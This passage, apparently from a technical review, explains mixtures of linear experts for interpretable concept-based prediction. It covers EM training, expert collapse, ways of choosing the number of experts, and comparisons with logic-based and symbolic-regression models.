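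When the selector is linear, the whole model can fit in a few lines. Ismail and colleagues print one for electricity use with two experts, each a weighted sum of the last three readings. A reader can check this model completely, but will learn little from its division into two experts because they are almost the same, with no weight differing by more than 0.06.

An opaque selector can also make the experts worse. In an artificial dataset, the answer equaled one of three features, depending on the case. A linear selector and a neural selector both sorted most cases correctly. Every expert trained with the linear selector put its largest weight on the right feature, but one trained with the neural selector did not. The training method did not prevent this error, but someone reading the weights would notice it, which is an argument for a list of experts that people can inspect.

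Ismail and colleagues also ran a small user study with 15 people and 77 examples from the sales data. Participants saw an input and an explanation, and had to say whether the predicted sales would rise, fall or stay the same after a change to the input. They were right 69% of the time when the explanation was the chosen linear expert, and 42% of the time when it was a SHAP explanation of a neural network's prediction. SHAP is a common method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The result is good evidence that an expert's weights help people more than an after-the-fact explanation of a black box. The study didn't compare the experts with one linear model for all inputs, so it doesn't show how much harder the model is to understand when it is divided into 20 experts.

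### Experts with only a few features

Folino, Pontieri and Sabatino (2024), in *Effective and Interpretable Outcome Prediction by Training Sparse Mixtures of Linear Experts*, made the list much shorter. They predict how an unfinished process will end from hospital records, such as those of patients treated for sepsis. The selector and the six experts are all logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. The inputs are again raw features, such as whether a patient has received intravenous fluid. After training, the method keeps the 2 to 8 most important features in each expert and in the selector, and sets all other weights to zero. Different experts can keep different features.

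The team measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). With 8 features per expert, the mixture beat a single logistic regression on six of the seven datasets and raised the average AUC by about 0.05. Most of that increase came from two datasets. The paper claims an average improvement of more than 20%, but the improvement calculated from its published scores is about 8%, even with the best number of features for each dataset.

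Without the limit on features, the six experts did worse than the single model on five of the seven datasets, so the limit was essential. The single model had no such limit, so part of the improvement may come from dropping features rather than from having several experts. A sparse single model would have been a fairer comparison.

The paper prints one complete set of experts, for predicting whether a sepsis patient will leave the hospital with the most common type of discharge. The six experts have four weights each and together use 20 of the 86 features. Meeting the temperature criterion for an inflammatory response has a weight of −0.41 in one expert and 0.55 in another, a difference that a single table of weights can't represent. But with four features per expert, the AUC on this dataset is 0.61, below the single model's 0.70. It takes six features per expert to reach 0.72.

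### Logic experts on named concepts

Some mixtures include a fallback for inputs that no readable expert handles well. Ismail and colleagues built one with an extra selector that can send an input to an already trained neural network. In one such model, small decision trees handled 43% of the inputs from the sales data, and the overall error was 452, about the same as the network's own.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, applied a similar idea to concepts. Their method, called Route, Interpret, Repeat, starts from a trained image classifier and takes over its cases step by step:

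1. The method predicts named concepts, such as "grey legs", from the classifier's internal features.
2. A selector, which is a small neural network, looks at the concepts and decides whether the first expert should handle the picture. The selector has to pass on a minimum share of the pictures.
3. The expert learns to reproduce the classifier's answers on those pictures. It is a network from which one can extract logical rules over the concepts.
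4. The last layers of the classifier train again on what remains, and the process repeats with a new selector and a new expert.

The team stopped adding experts when they covered at least 90% of the pictures or the remaining network's accuracy fell below 70%, which took three to six experts. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules used a solid belly pattern and another's used a multicoloured back. A single set of rules used the same concepts for every picture of the species.

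The fairest comparison is with one logic model over concepts from the same classifier. The bird and animal figures below are accuracies, and the medical figures are AUCs.

| Model | Birds (ResNet) | Animals (ViT) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One logic model | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Several experts, only the cases they cover | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
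| Several experts and the remaining network, all cases | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Original classifier | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The experts' own scores exclude the 2% to 10% of cases they don't cover, which are also the hardest. Over all cases, the mixture beat the single logic model in five of the paper's seven comparisons and lost in two. Using several rule sets seems to help when a single set performs much worse than the classifier, as with the skin lesions, and may do slight harm when a single set already performs almost as well.

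Ghosh and colleagues also give an example of how reading the rules can be useful. They trained a classifier on pictures in which waterbirds mostly appeared on water. It recognised 96% of the waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land, and the extracted rules for one misclassified waterbird contained the concept "forest". After the team removed the background information from the classifier and extracted new experts, accuracy was about 90% on both backgrounds.

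In this method the selectors read the concepts, so correcting a concept can also change which expert answers. In Lin-M-CBE it can't, because the selector works from the picture. Suppose that two linear experts compute the product of two digits, one for a up to 4 and one for a from 5 up, and that the model mistakes the 7 in 7 × 9 for a 1. A person corrects a to 7, but the selector has already chosen the expert for small digits:

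y = 4.5a + 2b − 9

This gives 40.5. The other expert, 4.5a + 7b − 31.5, would have given exactly 63.

### How far the older results carry over

| Model | Inputs of the experts | Experts | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | raw features | linear models or small trees | linear or neural, reads features and past errors |
| Ghosh and colleagues | named concepts | logical rules | neural, reads concepts |
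| Folino and colleagues | raw features | sparse logistic regressions | sparse logistic regression, reads features |
| De Santis and colleagues | named concepts | linear functions | neural, reads the input |

According to De Santis and colleagues, no earlier model had used several linear functions of concepts. Earlier results cover either linear experts or named concepts, but not both.

The work on raw features most strongly supports the claim that a few linear functions can replace a complex one. Whether they can depends on how the inputs relate to the answer, and shouldn't depend on whether the inputs are measurements or concepts. The observation that a neural selector can account for most of a model's performance probably applies to Lin-M-CBE too, since it has a neural selector.

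The accuracy figures carry over less well. Unlike the number of customers, which is measured, "curved bill" is predicted and can be wrong, and a wrong prediction affects a linear expert even when the selector has chosen correctly. The tables also had few classes or a numerical answer. With 200 species, each additional expert adds 200 sums, and each sum is fitted to fewer training pictures.

Experiments on raw features also provide almost no evidence about missing concepts. In these experiments, the experts receive everything the selector does except the past errors, so the selector can add little information that the experts lack, unlike in the hidden-sign example.

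## How a mixture of linear experts is trained

The training data has no labels showing which expert should handle each input, so training has to find the grouping of inputs and the experts' formulas at the same time. Each depends on the other, because an expert's formula depends on the examples assigned to it, and the best expert for an example depends on the formulas. The usual solution is to start with rough guesses and improve the grouping and the formulas in turn.

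### The training objective

When the answer is a number, expert m predicts ŷₘ = wₘ · c + βₘ, and the model treats the true answer as this prediction plus random noise with variance σ². The likelihood of an answer y under expert m is therefore

p(y | c, m) = exp(−(y − ŷₘ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

It is highest when the prediction is exactly right and falls quickly as the error grows. Training maximises the logarithm of the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data, which for one example is

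log p(c | x) + log Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, m)

The first term trains the concept encoder, and the second trains the selector and the experts. When the answer is a class, p(y | c, m) is the probability that expert m assigns to the correct class, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, one good expert is enough for a high value. Suppose the selector gives two experts equal probability and both fit the answer exactly. Making one of them as wrong as possible lowers the logarithm by only log 2, or 0.69. An expert can therefore specialise, because its errors on examples that another expert handles well lower the logarithm only a little.

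The squared error of a blended output has the opposite effect. With pₘ short for p(m | x), the two ways of measuring squared error are related by

Σₘ pₘ (y − ŷₘ)² = (y − Σₘ pₘ ŷₘ)² + Σₘ pₘ (ŷₘ − Σₖ pₖ ŷₖ)²

The left side is the average error of an expert drawn at random. The right side is the error of the blend plus the spread of the experts around the blend. Training on the blend's error alone does not penalize the spread, so the experts' predictions can differ by any amount as long as their errors cancel.

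In the hidden-sign example, training on the blend can produce a perfect score with two wrong formulas. Suppose the experts are y = a + 2b and y = a − 2b, and the selector weights them 75% and 25% on pictures with a plus sign, and 25% and 75% on pictures with a minus sign. The blend is then exactly a + b for plus signs and a − b for minus signs. But for 3 + 2, a model that draws one expert would output 7 or −1. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, training on the blend can also overfit badly, because it makes the model much more powerful than separately trained predictors.

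### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to maximise a likelihood that has a sum inside the logarithm. It alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the responsibility of each expert for each example:

rₘ = p(m | x) p(y | c, m) / Σₖ p(k | x) p(y | c, k)

The selector computes p(m | x) without using the correct answer, and the responsibility rₘ updates that probability using the answer. If the selector gives two experts equal probability, and they assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct species, their responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

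The M-step then keeps the responsibilities fixed and adjusts the selector and the experts. It works because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For any numbers rₘ that are positive and add up to one, this means that

log Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, m) ≥ Σₘ rₘ log [ p(m | x) p(y | c, m) / rₘ ]

The E-step sets the rₘ to the responsibilities, which makes the two sides equal. The M-step then raises the right side, so the left side must rise by at least as much. A round of EM therefore never lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

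The right side also splits into separate problems, one for each expert and one for the selector. With numerical answers, expert m has to minimise

Σᵢ rᵢₘ (yᵢ − wₘ · cᵢ − βₘ)²

where i runs over the training examples. This is weighted least squares, an ordinary linear fit in which each example counts in proportion to its responsibility. It has an exact solution. If C is the table of concept values with an added column of ones, and Rₘ is a diagonal matrix of the responsibilities, the weights and the constant are (CᵀRₘC)⁻¹CᵀRₘy. With classes, each expert is a weighted logistic regression instead, which takes several iterations to fit.

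The selector is trained to maximise Σᵢ Σₘ rᵢₘ log p(m | xᵢ). This is ordinary classifier training, except that the labels are responsibilities instead of certain classes. Jacobs and Jordan showed that gradient training also moves the selector's probabilities towards the responsibilities. When the selector turns weighted sums into probabilities, no formula gives the maximum directly, so each round needs an inner loop of smaller steps. Xu, Jordan and Hinton proposed a different form for the selector, which removes the need to choose a step size and made training faster in their simulations. This form can't be used when the selector is a general neural network, as in Lin-M-CBE.

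### One step by hand

Take a picture of 3 + 2 and a picture of 3 − 2. In both, a = 3 and b = 2, and the answers are 5 and 1. Let σ² be 1, let the selector give both experts a probability of 0.5, and let the experts start as

expert 1: y = a + 0.5b

expert 2: y = a − 0.5b

Expert 1 predicts 4 for both pictures and expert 2 predicts 2. When the answer is 5, they are off by 1 and 3, so their likelihoods are proportional to e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and e^(−4.5) = 0.011. Dividing each number by their sum gives responsibilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. When the answer is 1, expert 1 is off by 3 and expert 2 by 1, so the responsibilities are about 0.02 and 0.98.

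To keep the M-step short, let only the weight on b change. A weight of 1 fits the first picture exactly, and a weight of −1 fits the second. Because b is the same in both pictures, weighted least squares simply averages these two values according to the responsibilities:

expert 1: 0.982 × 1 + 0.018 × (−1) = 0.964

expert 2: 0.018 × 1 + 0.982 × (−1) = −0.964

One round has moved the weights from ±0.5 to ±0.964, and a second round moves them to ±0.999.

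If the selector's input includes the sign, it also learns to give expert 1 a probability of 98% on the first picture and 2% on the second. In the next round, the wrong expert's responsibility falls below 0.00001. If the selector received only the digits, both pictures would be the same input and its probabilities would stay at 50%. The experts would still become almost exactly right, because training uses the answers to sort the examples, but the finished model would have to guess which expert to use.

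The example also shows why the choice of error measure matters so much early in training. The likelihood is the refined measure that Jacobs and colleagues used in their simulations. The table shows the push that one gradient step gives to expert 1's weight on b, which is the expert's share of the learning × the error × b. A positive total moves the weight from 0.5 towards 1.

| Training measure | Picture of 3 + 2 | Picture of 3 − 2 | Total |
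|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the blend | 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × (−2) × 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Average squared error of a drawn expert | 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × (−3) × 2 = −3 | −2 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.982 × 1 × 2 = 1.964 | 0.018 × (−3) × 2 = −0.108 | 1.856 |

With the blend, the weight doesn't move. The average error pulls it back towards 0, where both experts become the compromise y = a. Only the likelihood separates the experts here, because the responsibilities nearly remove the picture that expert 1 fits badly. The other two measures can also separate them once the selector distinguishes the pictures clearly enough. Jacobs and colleagues say that the average error works in practice.

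If the selector stays at 50%, the whole process follows a simple formula. When the experts start with weights of u and −u on b, one round of EM gives

new u = tanh(b² u / σ²)

tanh(x) is almost equal to x when x is near zero, and it levels off at 1 as x grows. Here b² / σ² is 4, so a starting weight of 0.01 grows to 0.04, 0.16, 0.56, 0.98 and 0.999 in five rounds. A starting weight of exactly 0 never changes, because two identical experts always have equal responsibilities.

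The assumed noise also matters. If σ² is larger than 4, then b² / σ² is below 1, so u shrinks in every round and the experts merge, with the difference between 5 and 1 counted as noise. If each expert learns its own variance, the variance can instead become too small, because an expert that fits one example exactly can make that example's likelihood infinite by shrinking its variance to zero. A lower limit on the variance prevents this.

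### The training procedure for Lin-M-CBE

De Santis and colleagues give the mixture likelihood as their objective, but they train with gradient steps and a different way of assigning examples to experts. They train the concept encoder, the selector and the experts together on stored features from a pretrained network, for up to 600 passes through the data. Training minimises the concept error plus 0.1 times the answer error.

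During training, the experts receive the true concepts, as in the independent regime of Koh and colleagues. This keeps the answer error from distorting the concepts, but the experts never learn to allow for the encoder's mistakes. In the digit task, the predicted digits were off by 0.93 on average. The learned linear experts had an average error of 2.74. A version with the four true formulas still had an average error of 2.67, which can only come from misread digits and wrong choices of formula.

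#### Choosing an expert during training

Drawing one expert at random is a problem for gradient training. A small change in the selector's probabilities usually leaves the draw unchanged, so training gets no information about which way to adjust them. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the draw with a set of weights:

sₘ = exp((log pₘ + gₘ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((log pₖ + gₖ) / τ)

Each gₘ is fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution, so expert m has the largest value of log pₘ + gₘ with probability exactly pₘ. The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the expert with the largest value. At a low temperature, that expert gets nearly all the weight, as if a single expert had been drawn, while at a high temperature the weights are more even and change smoothly with the selector's output.

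De Santis and colleagues lower τ from 2 to 0.05 during training. If we ignore the noise, a selector that gives two experts 90% and 10% produces weights of 75% and 25% at τ = 2, and practically 100% and 0% at τ = 0.05. Early on, then, most experts can learn from most examples, and the selector can still change the grouping easily. Starting at 0.05 would risk fixing a grouping that is still arbitrary. Staying at 2 could allow experts such as a + 2b and a − 2b, which are only right when blended. (The paper doesn't specify whether the soft weights multiply the experts' outputs directly or the code rounds them first.)

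For numerical answers, the procedure uses the squared error instead of the mixture likelihood. At low temperatures this amounts to the average squared error of a drawn expert, the measure in the middle row of the table. Reducing this average error still raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because setting rₘ equal to p(m | x) in the inequality behind EM turns the right side into the average error, apart from constants. But an expert's share of the learning now depends only on the selector, not on how well the expert fits the answer, so the experts can specialise only as fast as the selector learns to tell the cases apart.

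#### Removing small weights

The procedure adds an L1 penalty, which is 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the absolute weights, and a squared penalty on the constants. Gradient steps rarely make a weight exactly zero, so once training converges, the team sets every weight smaller than 10⁻⁶ to zero and freezes it. The other weights then train for up to 600 more passes to compensate for the removed ones.

With these settings the step removes almost nothing. On a set of animal pictures with 50 classes and 85 concepts, the version with one expert kept 4,249 of its 4,250 weights on average. The threshold is probably too low, because with learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹, a weight hovering around zero can easily jump across such a narrow band. A label-free CBM, by comparison, has 25 to 35 weights per class. Lin-M-CBE would need a much stronger penalty or a higher threshold to have that few, and the published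 accuracies don't show how much less accurate it would then be.

#### Drawing an expert at test time

At test time the model picks a single expert at random according to the selector's probabilities, as its probability formula assumes. Always taking the most probable expert would also give one readable formula per answer, with fewer errors. If the selector gives two experts accurate probabilities of 90% and 10%, the most probable expert is the right one 90% of the time. A random draw is right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and it can give different answers for the same picture. The difference almost disappears when the selector is nearly certain.

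### What can go wrong

The most common failure is expert collapse, in which the selector sends all the data to one expert. An expert that starts slightly better gets a larger share of the learning and improves faster, so the selector sends it more examples. Every expert's share contains the factor p(m | x), the selector's probability for expert m on input x, so an expert whose probability is close to zero for every input stops learning. If only one expert remains in use, the mixture becomes an ordinary CBM. Some unused experts are harmless if the others are enough for the task, as in the 1991 vowel experiments.

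A common remedy is a penalty for using the experts unevenly. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, measured what this costs. They generated data from six linear rules and fitted 16 experts. To see how many experts a model really used, they calculated

effective number of experts = 1 / Σₘ ρₘ²

where ρₘ is expert m's average share of the inputs. Two experts with equal shares count as 2, and two experts with shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.22.

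When the six rules were equally common, training without a penalty succeeded in every run and used 6.09 effective experts. When some rules were more common than others, it succeeded in 85% of runs and used 3.82 effective experts, close to the true value of 3.79. A strong penalty reduced the success rate to between 25% and 45%. A mild penalty left the success rate unchanged but spread the inputs over more experts than necessary. This is a demanding test of balancing, because the penalty encouraged equal use of all 16 experts when there were only six rules.

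Even with the right number of experts, balancing does harm when some cases are more common than others. If 90% of the pictures have a plus sign and two experts must each take half, the expert that handles subtraction receives four additions for every subtraction, so it will learn something closer to addition. De Santis and colleagues mention that a penalty on the selector could enforce equal shares, but they don't use one. Their high starting temperature is gentler because it gives every expert a chance to learn early on without requiring equal use later.

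The starting values also affect the result. Random starting weights keep the experts from staying identical, but with three or more groups, training can still get stuck at a poor fit. For example, two experts can split one group while a third covers two, and any small change to an expert makes the fit worse. Candocia and colleagues cite a proof that EM usually gets stuck like this when it fits three or more clusters of points from a random start, even with unlimited data.

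The simplest remedy is to train several times and keep the run with the best result on held-out data, which multiplies the compute needed for training. De Santis and colleagues ran every model five times and reported averages, so their figures include the unlucky runs. On the arithmetic word problems, the average error was 5.43 ± 0.09 with one expert and 2.49 ± 0.28 with five (95% confidence intervals). The model with five experts was much more accurate, but its error varied more between runs.

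The numbering of the experts is arbitrary as well. Swapping two experts along with their selector outputs doesn't change any prediction, so a model with five experts has 120 equivalent versions. In the worked example, expert 1 learns addition only because its weight on b started positive. The arbitrary numbering doesn't affect accuracy, but it rules out averaging the weights of several runs. If expert 1 is a + b in one run and a − b in another, the average is y = a, which is wrong for both signs. Anyone comparing or interpreting experts across runs has to match them by their weights first. An expert with a known, frozen formula keeps the same number in every run.

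### Choosing the number of experts

De Santis and colleagues tried one to five experts on each task. The first two columns of results are average errors and the last two are accuracies.

| Experts | Digits | Word problems | Birds, reduced concept set | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.54 | 5.43 | 54.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 5.94 | 4.15 | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.98 | 68.5% | 70.0% |
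| 4 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 68.6% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 2.52 | 2.49 | 69.1% | 70.5% |

On the bird data, a second expert helps a lot when many concepts are missing but very little when none are. Further experts add almost nothing in either case. On the digit data, the error is still falling at five experts, even though the task has only four rules.

Setting M to the true number of rules doesn't guarantee one expert per rule. With four experts on the digits, the team obtained these formulas:

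3.77a + 3.73b − 1.04

2.65a + 2.65b − 1.35

1.08a + 1.01b − 0.22

0.69a − 0.58b + 0.31

The third expert is addition. The first two both look like parts of multiplication, and the last seems to be a compromise between subtraction and division. Minimizing the squared error favors this arrangement. A single linear fit to the product a × b has an average squared error of 68, and two experts that divide the range of a between them reduce it to 16.5. Subtraction and division give much smaller numbers, so merging them adds much less error than splitting multiplication removes. The best set of linear formulas therefore differs from the set of true rules when some of those rules aren't linear.

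For their intervention tests, the team chose M with a rule of thumb. They plotted the error against the size of the model and drew a straight line from the smallest model to the most accurate one. Then they took the point furthest from the line, where adding experts starts to help less. Applied to the errors in the table, this rule gives three experts for both the digits and the word problems, one fewer than the number of rules. The result also depends on the largest M tried, since this determines where the line ends.

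A model with a large M doesn't always use many formulas. Five experts on the birds have 1,000 weighted sums, one per species and expert, but the published size of that model corresponds to only about 264. The size seems to count only the sums that the predictor uses. If so, most species get nearly all their answers from a single expert. The count is consistent with one expert handling almost every species or with each expert handling a different group of species.

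### When training provably succeeds

Another way to choose M is to fit more experts than the task seems to need and then remove the unused ones. Candocia and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the extra experts make training succeed when the selector starts from random settings. To their knowledge, their result is the first such guarantee for training the selector and the experts together on the likelihood.

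Their data come from K true rules. To generate an example, one first draws a rule, then draws the input x from a round Gaussian cluster with that rule's center μ, and finally computes the answer as a weighted sum of x plus noise with a variance of 1. Each rule therefore has its own region of the input space. The matching selector compares the distances from x to the centers:

pₘ ∝ πₘ exp(−‖x − μₘ‖² / 2)

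Here πₘ is how common rule m is. Expanding the square gives ‖x‖² − 2 x · μₘ + ‖μₘ‖². The first term is the same for every expert, so it cancels, leaving exp(μₘ · x + a constant) divided by the sum over all experts. This is Jordan and Jacobs's 1994 selector with an added constant.

The model has M experts, where M is larger than K. Training places the M centers on randomly drawn inputs, fits each expert by least squares to the data near its center, and then alternates between updating the frequencies πₘ and taking a gradient step on the centers and experts together. Candocia and colleagues show that this gradient step on the M-step objective is the same as a gradient step on the likelihood.

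If the rules are about equally common, M has to be at least a constant times K log K, because every cluster needs a center near it from the start. With six equally likely clusters, six random draws hit all of them only 1.5% of the time, but 24 draws do so 93% of the time. If the clusters are also far enough apart, the theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the model comes as close to the true distribution as desired (down to a tiny limit). The number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and grows with the cube of the desired precision.

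The guarantee is about how well the whole model fits, and exact recovery of each formula was not the aim. The proof gives little insight into how experts learn their rules during training, because the first least-squares fit already puts every expert extremely close to a true rule. This happens because each window contains data from almost only one cluster. The proof mainly has to show that the centers move to the right places without making the experts less accurate.

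In experiments with 10,000 data points and up to 50 rules, the success rate rose sharply near M = K log K, which is about 60 experts for 20 rules. Runs with M close to K mostly failed when there were many rules. Experts with random starting weights did nearly as well as those with the least-squares start, so placing the centers well seems to matter more than starting with good formulas. With few spare experts, widely separated clusters were harder than close ones, because a center can't cross a wide gap to reach a cluster without one.

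Without a balancing penalty, the extra experts were also easy to remove. The team could keep only the experts with the largest πₘ, about as many as there were true rules, and lose almost no accuracy, even without retraining the model. With a strong penalty, nearly all the experts were needed.

Learned concepts violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The most important of these assumptions is that the selector and the experts receive the same x. In the hidden-sign example, additions and subtractions contain the same digits, so if x is the list of concepts, both rules have the same center and the separation is zero. If x is the picture, the centers may be far apart, but the answer isn't a weighted sum of the picture's features. Lin-M-CBE solves this task by giving the selector and the experts different inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

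The centers also have to be very far apart. For 16 experts and 112 inputs, the required distance is more than 42 standard deviations, multiplied by a large constant. Candocia and colleagues believe this distance grows with the number of experts because of their method of proof, and their experiments succeeded with much smaller distances. The proof also assumes unlimited data, numerical answers and exactly linear rules, whereas the bird task has yes-or-no concepts, 200 classes and a limited number of photographs.

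The same approach might still work for Lin-M-CBE. A user could give it many experts, leave out any balancing penalty, and, after training, delete the experts that the selector rarely chooses. Reviewers would then only have to read the remaining formulas. De Santis and colleagues tested at most five experts and didn't remove any after training, so their results don't show whether this works with learned concepts and a neural selector.

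## The case for other kinds of predictor

Lin-M-CBE stays readable because it has a fixed number of functions and each one is a weighted sum. Competing models drop one or both of these limits. Concept embedding models go furthest, putting an ordinary neural network between the concepts and the answer.

### New weights for every input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from an ordinary weighted sum and let a neural network set the weights:

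f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for input x. The formula omits a constant, which can also depend on x.

The main argument for such a model is that its explanations are exact. The weighted concept values add up to the score the model uses, whereas a method like SHAP estimates the contributions afterwards. In one test, adding slight noise to a picture of a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but changed the after-the-fact explanations considerably.

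An exact sum can still mislead. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that if the weights can vary freely, the model is nearly as powerful as any neural network and no easier to interpret. For example, if the task is to multiply two digits and the picture shows 7 × 3, each of these sums gives 21:

3a

7b

3a + 7b − 21

The first suggests that b doesn't matter, yet raising b from 3 to 4 raises the true answer by 7. Only the third sum predicts the right change for either digit, because its weights are the slopes of the product at that point. Training can favour such weights by adding a penalty:

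‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

∇f(x) describes how the score changes with each part of the input, and J(x) describes how the concepts change. The two terms are equal when the model behaves near x like the weighted sum it displays. For handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one, so making the weights more trustworthy reduced accuracy only slightly.

A varying set of weights can also be more accurate than a fixed one. On the COMPAS data, where the task is to predict a commercial risk score for reoffending, the network was 82.02% accurate and logistic regression 78.54%. With the penalty, the explanations for two people who differed only in the variable for race were more consistent than without it.

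These networks used raw features or concepts they had learned themselves. The team illustrated those concepts with sample pictures instead of naming them. In every experiment, the part that computes the weights was also more complex than the concept encoder. Much of the computation that distinguishes inputs can therefore happen in a part of the network that people can't interpret.

LICEM applies the idea to named concepts. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) reports how strongly predictions respond when someone changes a concept. For food quality in restaurant reviews, the response was 0.75 for LICEM, 0.29 for a concept embedding model and about zero for a CBM with a linear layer. For effectiveness in drug reviews, the response was 0.14 for LICEM and 0.43 for the concept embedding model, so LICEM's advantage depends on the data.

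The claim that LICEM loses little accuracy also holds only for some tasks. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, it matched the black box on arithmetic word problems (an average error of 0.77 against 0.79) but was 11 points less accurate on the birds.

A doctor who checks one diagnosis at a time may not mind that there is no finite list of sums, since each diagnosis comes with one sum. But someone who has to approve the model in advance can only read the sums for sample patients. The stability penalty helps with patients very similar to those in the sample, but it doesn't limit how much the weights can differ for anyone else.

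### Logical rules

A logical rule, such as "curved bill and not black wings", needs no weights. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of Debot and colleagues (2024) learns a fixed number of rule sets, and a selector chooses one for each input. Each rule requires, forbids or ignores each concept. Lin-M-CBE has the same structure but uses weighted sums instead of rules. The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) of Barbiero and colleagues (2023) produces a new rule for each input, as LICEM produces a new weighted sum.

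CMR's advantage is that people can check its whole list of rules in advance without comparing the sizes of weights. The rules can also be short. On the bird data with a reduced concept set, five rule sets used about 3,900 symbols, a fifth of what five linear experts needed, but the rule sets were 8 points less accurate.

Joining conditions with "and" makes a rule vulnerable to errors in the concepts. If the encoder gets each of a rule's k concepts right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability pᵏ. At 95% accuracy and 20 concepts, this is only 36%.

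A weighted sum tolerates more mistakes. Suppose each of the 20 conditions adds 1 when it holds, and the model accepts the class if the total reaches 17. The model can then accept the correct class despite three mistakes, and the chance of at most three is 98%. But it also accepts a bird that really differs in three concepts.

The next table compares this calculation with the accuracies that De Santis and colleagues measured. For CMR, the table shows the best result obtained using between one and five rule sets.

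| Task | Concepts | CMR's concept accuracy | All concepts right, if errors are independent | CMR | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, reduced concept set | 9 | 99.3% | 93% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Birds, reduced concept set | 22 | 95.8% | 39% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Animals | 85 | 99.5% | 68% | 96.6% | 26.0% |
| Birds | 112 | 95.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) | 143 | 78.5% | almost 0% | 13.6% | 17.2% |

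On the full bird data, CMR does no better than guessing among 200 species. In the first three rows, CMR does better than calculated, probably because mistakes cluster in the same difficult pictures and because a rule can ignore some concepts.

De Santis and colleagues blame the number of concepts. When they trained the models on random subsets of the bird and CIFAR-10 concepts, CMR and DCR became less accurate as the subsets grew, while the linear models improved. But CMR is as accurate with 85 animal concepts as with 9, so how accurately the concepts are predicted seems to matter at least as much as their number. DCR's failure on the same 85 concepts must have another cause, since its encoder was just as accurate.

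The training method probably made things worse. All of these models trained on the true concepts, where a long rule is as safe as a short one, so nothing discouraged rules from including concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. Logic can work on the bird data under other conditions. The single logic model of Ghosh and colleagues, a neural network with extractable rules, was 80% accurate.

### Formulas found by search

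Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits the data and is also short. A program keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and recombines them, and retains those with the best balance of error and length. De Santis and colleagues use it in Sym-M-CBE, a second mixture they propose alongside Lin-M-CBE. Training has three stages:

1. The concept encoder and the selector train together with small neural networks as temporary experts. This sorts the training data into one group per expert.
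2. For each group, a program called PySR searches for a formula that reproduces the temporary expert's predictions. It keeps 40 populations of 60 formulas each.
3. The formulas replace the networks, and the numbers in them train further together with the encoder and the selector. The structure of each formula stays fixed.

The clearest success is a task with pictures of a swinging pendulum and a lamp. The concepts are the pendulum's angle θ and the angle of the light, and the answer is the horizontal position of the ball. The true rule is

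y = 8 sin(θ) + 10

For the pendulum, a ball on an arm of length 8 with its pivot at position 10, Sym-M-CBE found 8.00006 sin(θ) + 9.99994 and correctly left out the light. A single linear expert learned roughly 2.36θ + 10, which gives 17.4 instead of 10 when the pendulum points straight up. On the word problems, Sym-M-CBE found all four true formulas almost exactly, including N₂ × (N₀ + N₁).

#### How reliably the search finds the rule

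To measure how close the formulas come to the true ones, the team used tree edit distance, which counts the symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into another. The paper's two sets of results disagree:

| Distance from the true formulas | Pendulum | Digits | Word problems | Shape positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sym-M-CBE, main text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 13.00 |
| Sym-M-CBE, appendix | 7.02 ± 10.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 9.85 |
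| Lin-M-CBE, appendix | 5.71 | 4.70 | 15.00 | 17.40 |

According to the appendix, the symbolic formulas for the pendulum are on average further from the true rule than a plain weighted sum is. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The wide interval around that average suggests that some runs found the exact rule and others found something much longer. The size of the formulas is consistent with this, since the true rule has 6 symbols and the formulas found with one expert averaged 13.

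The last column is similarly odd. The task is to compute exp(sin(2πx) + cos(2πy)) from a shape's position, and the paper prints a learned formula that matches this almost perfectly, even though the distances are large. The printed formulas are probably among the better results, so a user would be wise to run the search several times.

#### The user's choice of operations

Users choose which operations the search may use, so anyone who finds sines hard to read can exclude them. They can change the choice later without repeating the first stage, although the third stage still adjusts the encoder and the selector. The team tried three sets of operations. The last row shows the temporary neural networks for comparison.

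| Operations | Pendulum: error | Pendulum: symbols | Word problems: error | Word problems: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + and − | 3.80 | 3 | 2.73 | 4 |
| +, − and × | 2.12 | 19 | 1.29 | 24 |
| also sine, exponential and others | 0.46 | 6 | 1.36 | 24 |
| Neural networks | 0.46 | 706 | 1.05 | 3,592 |

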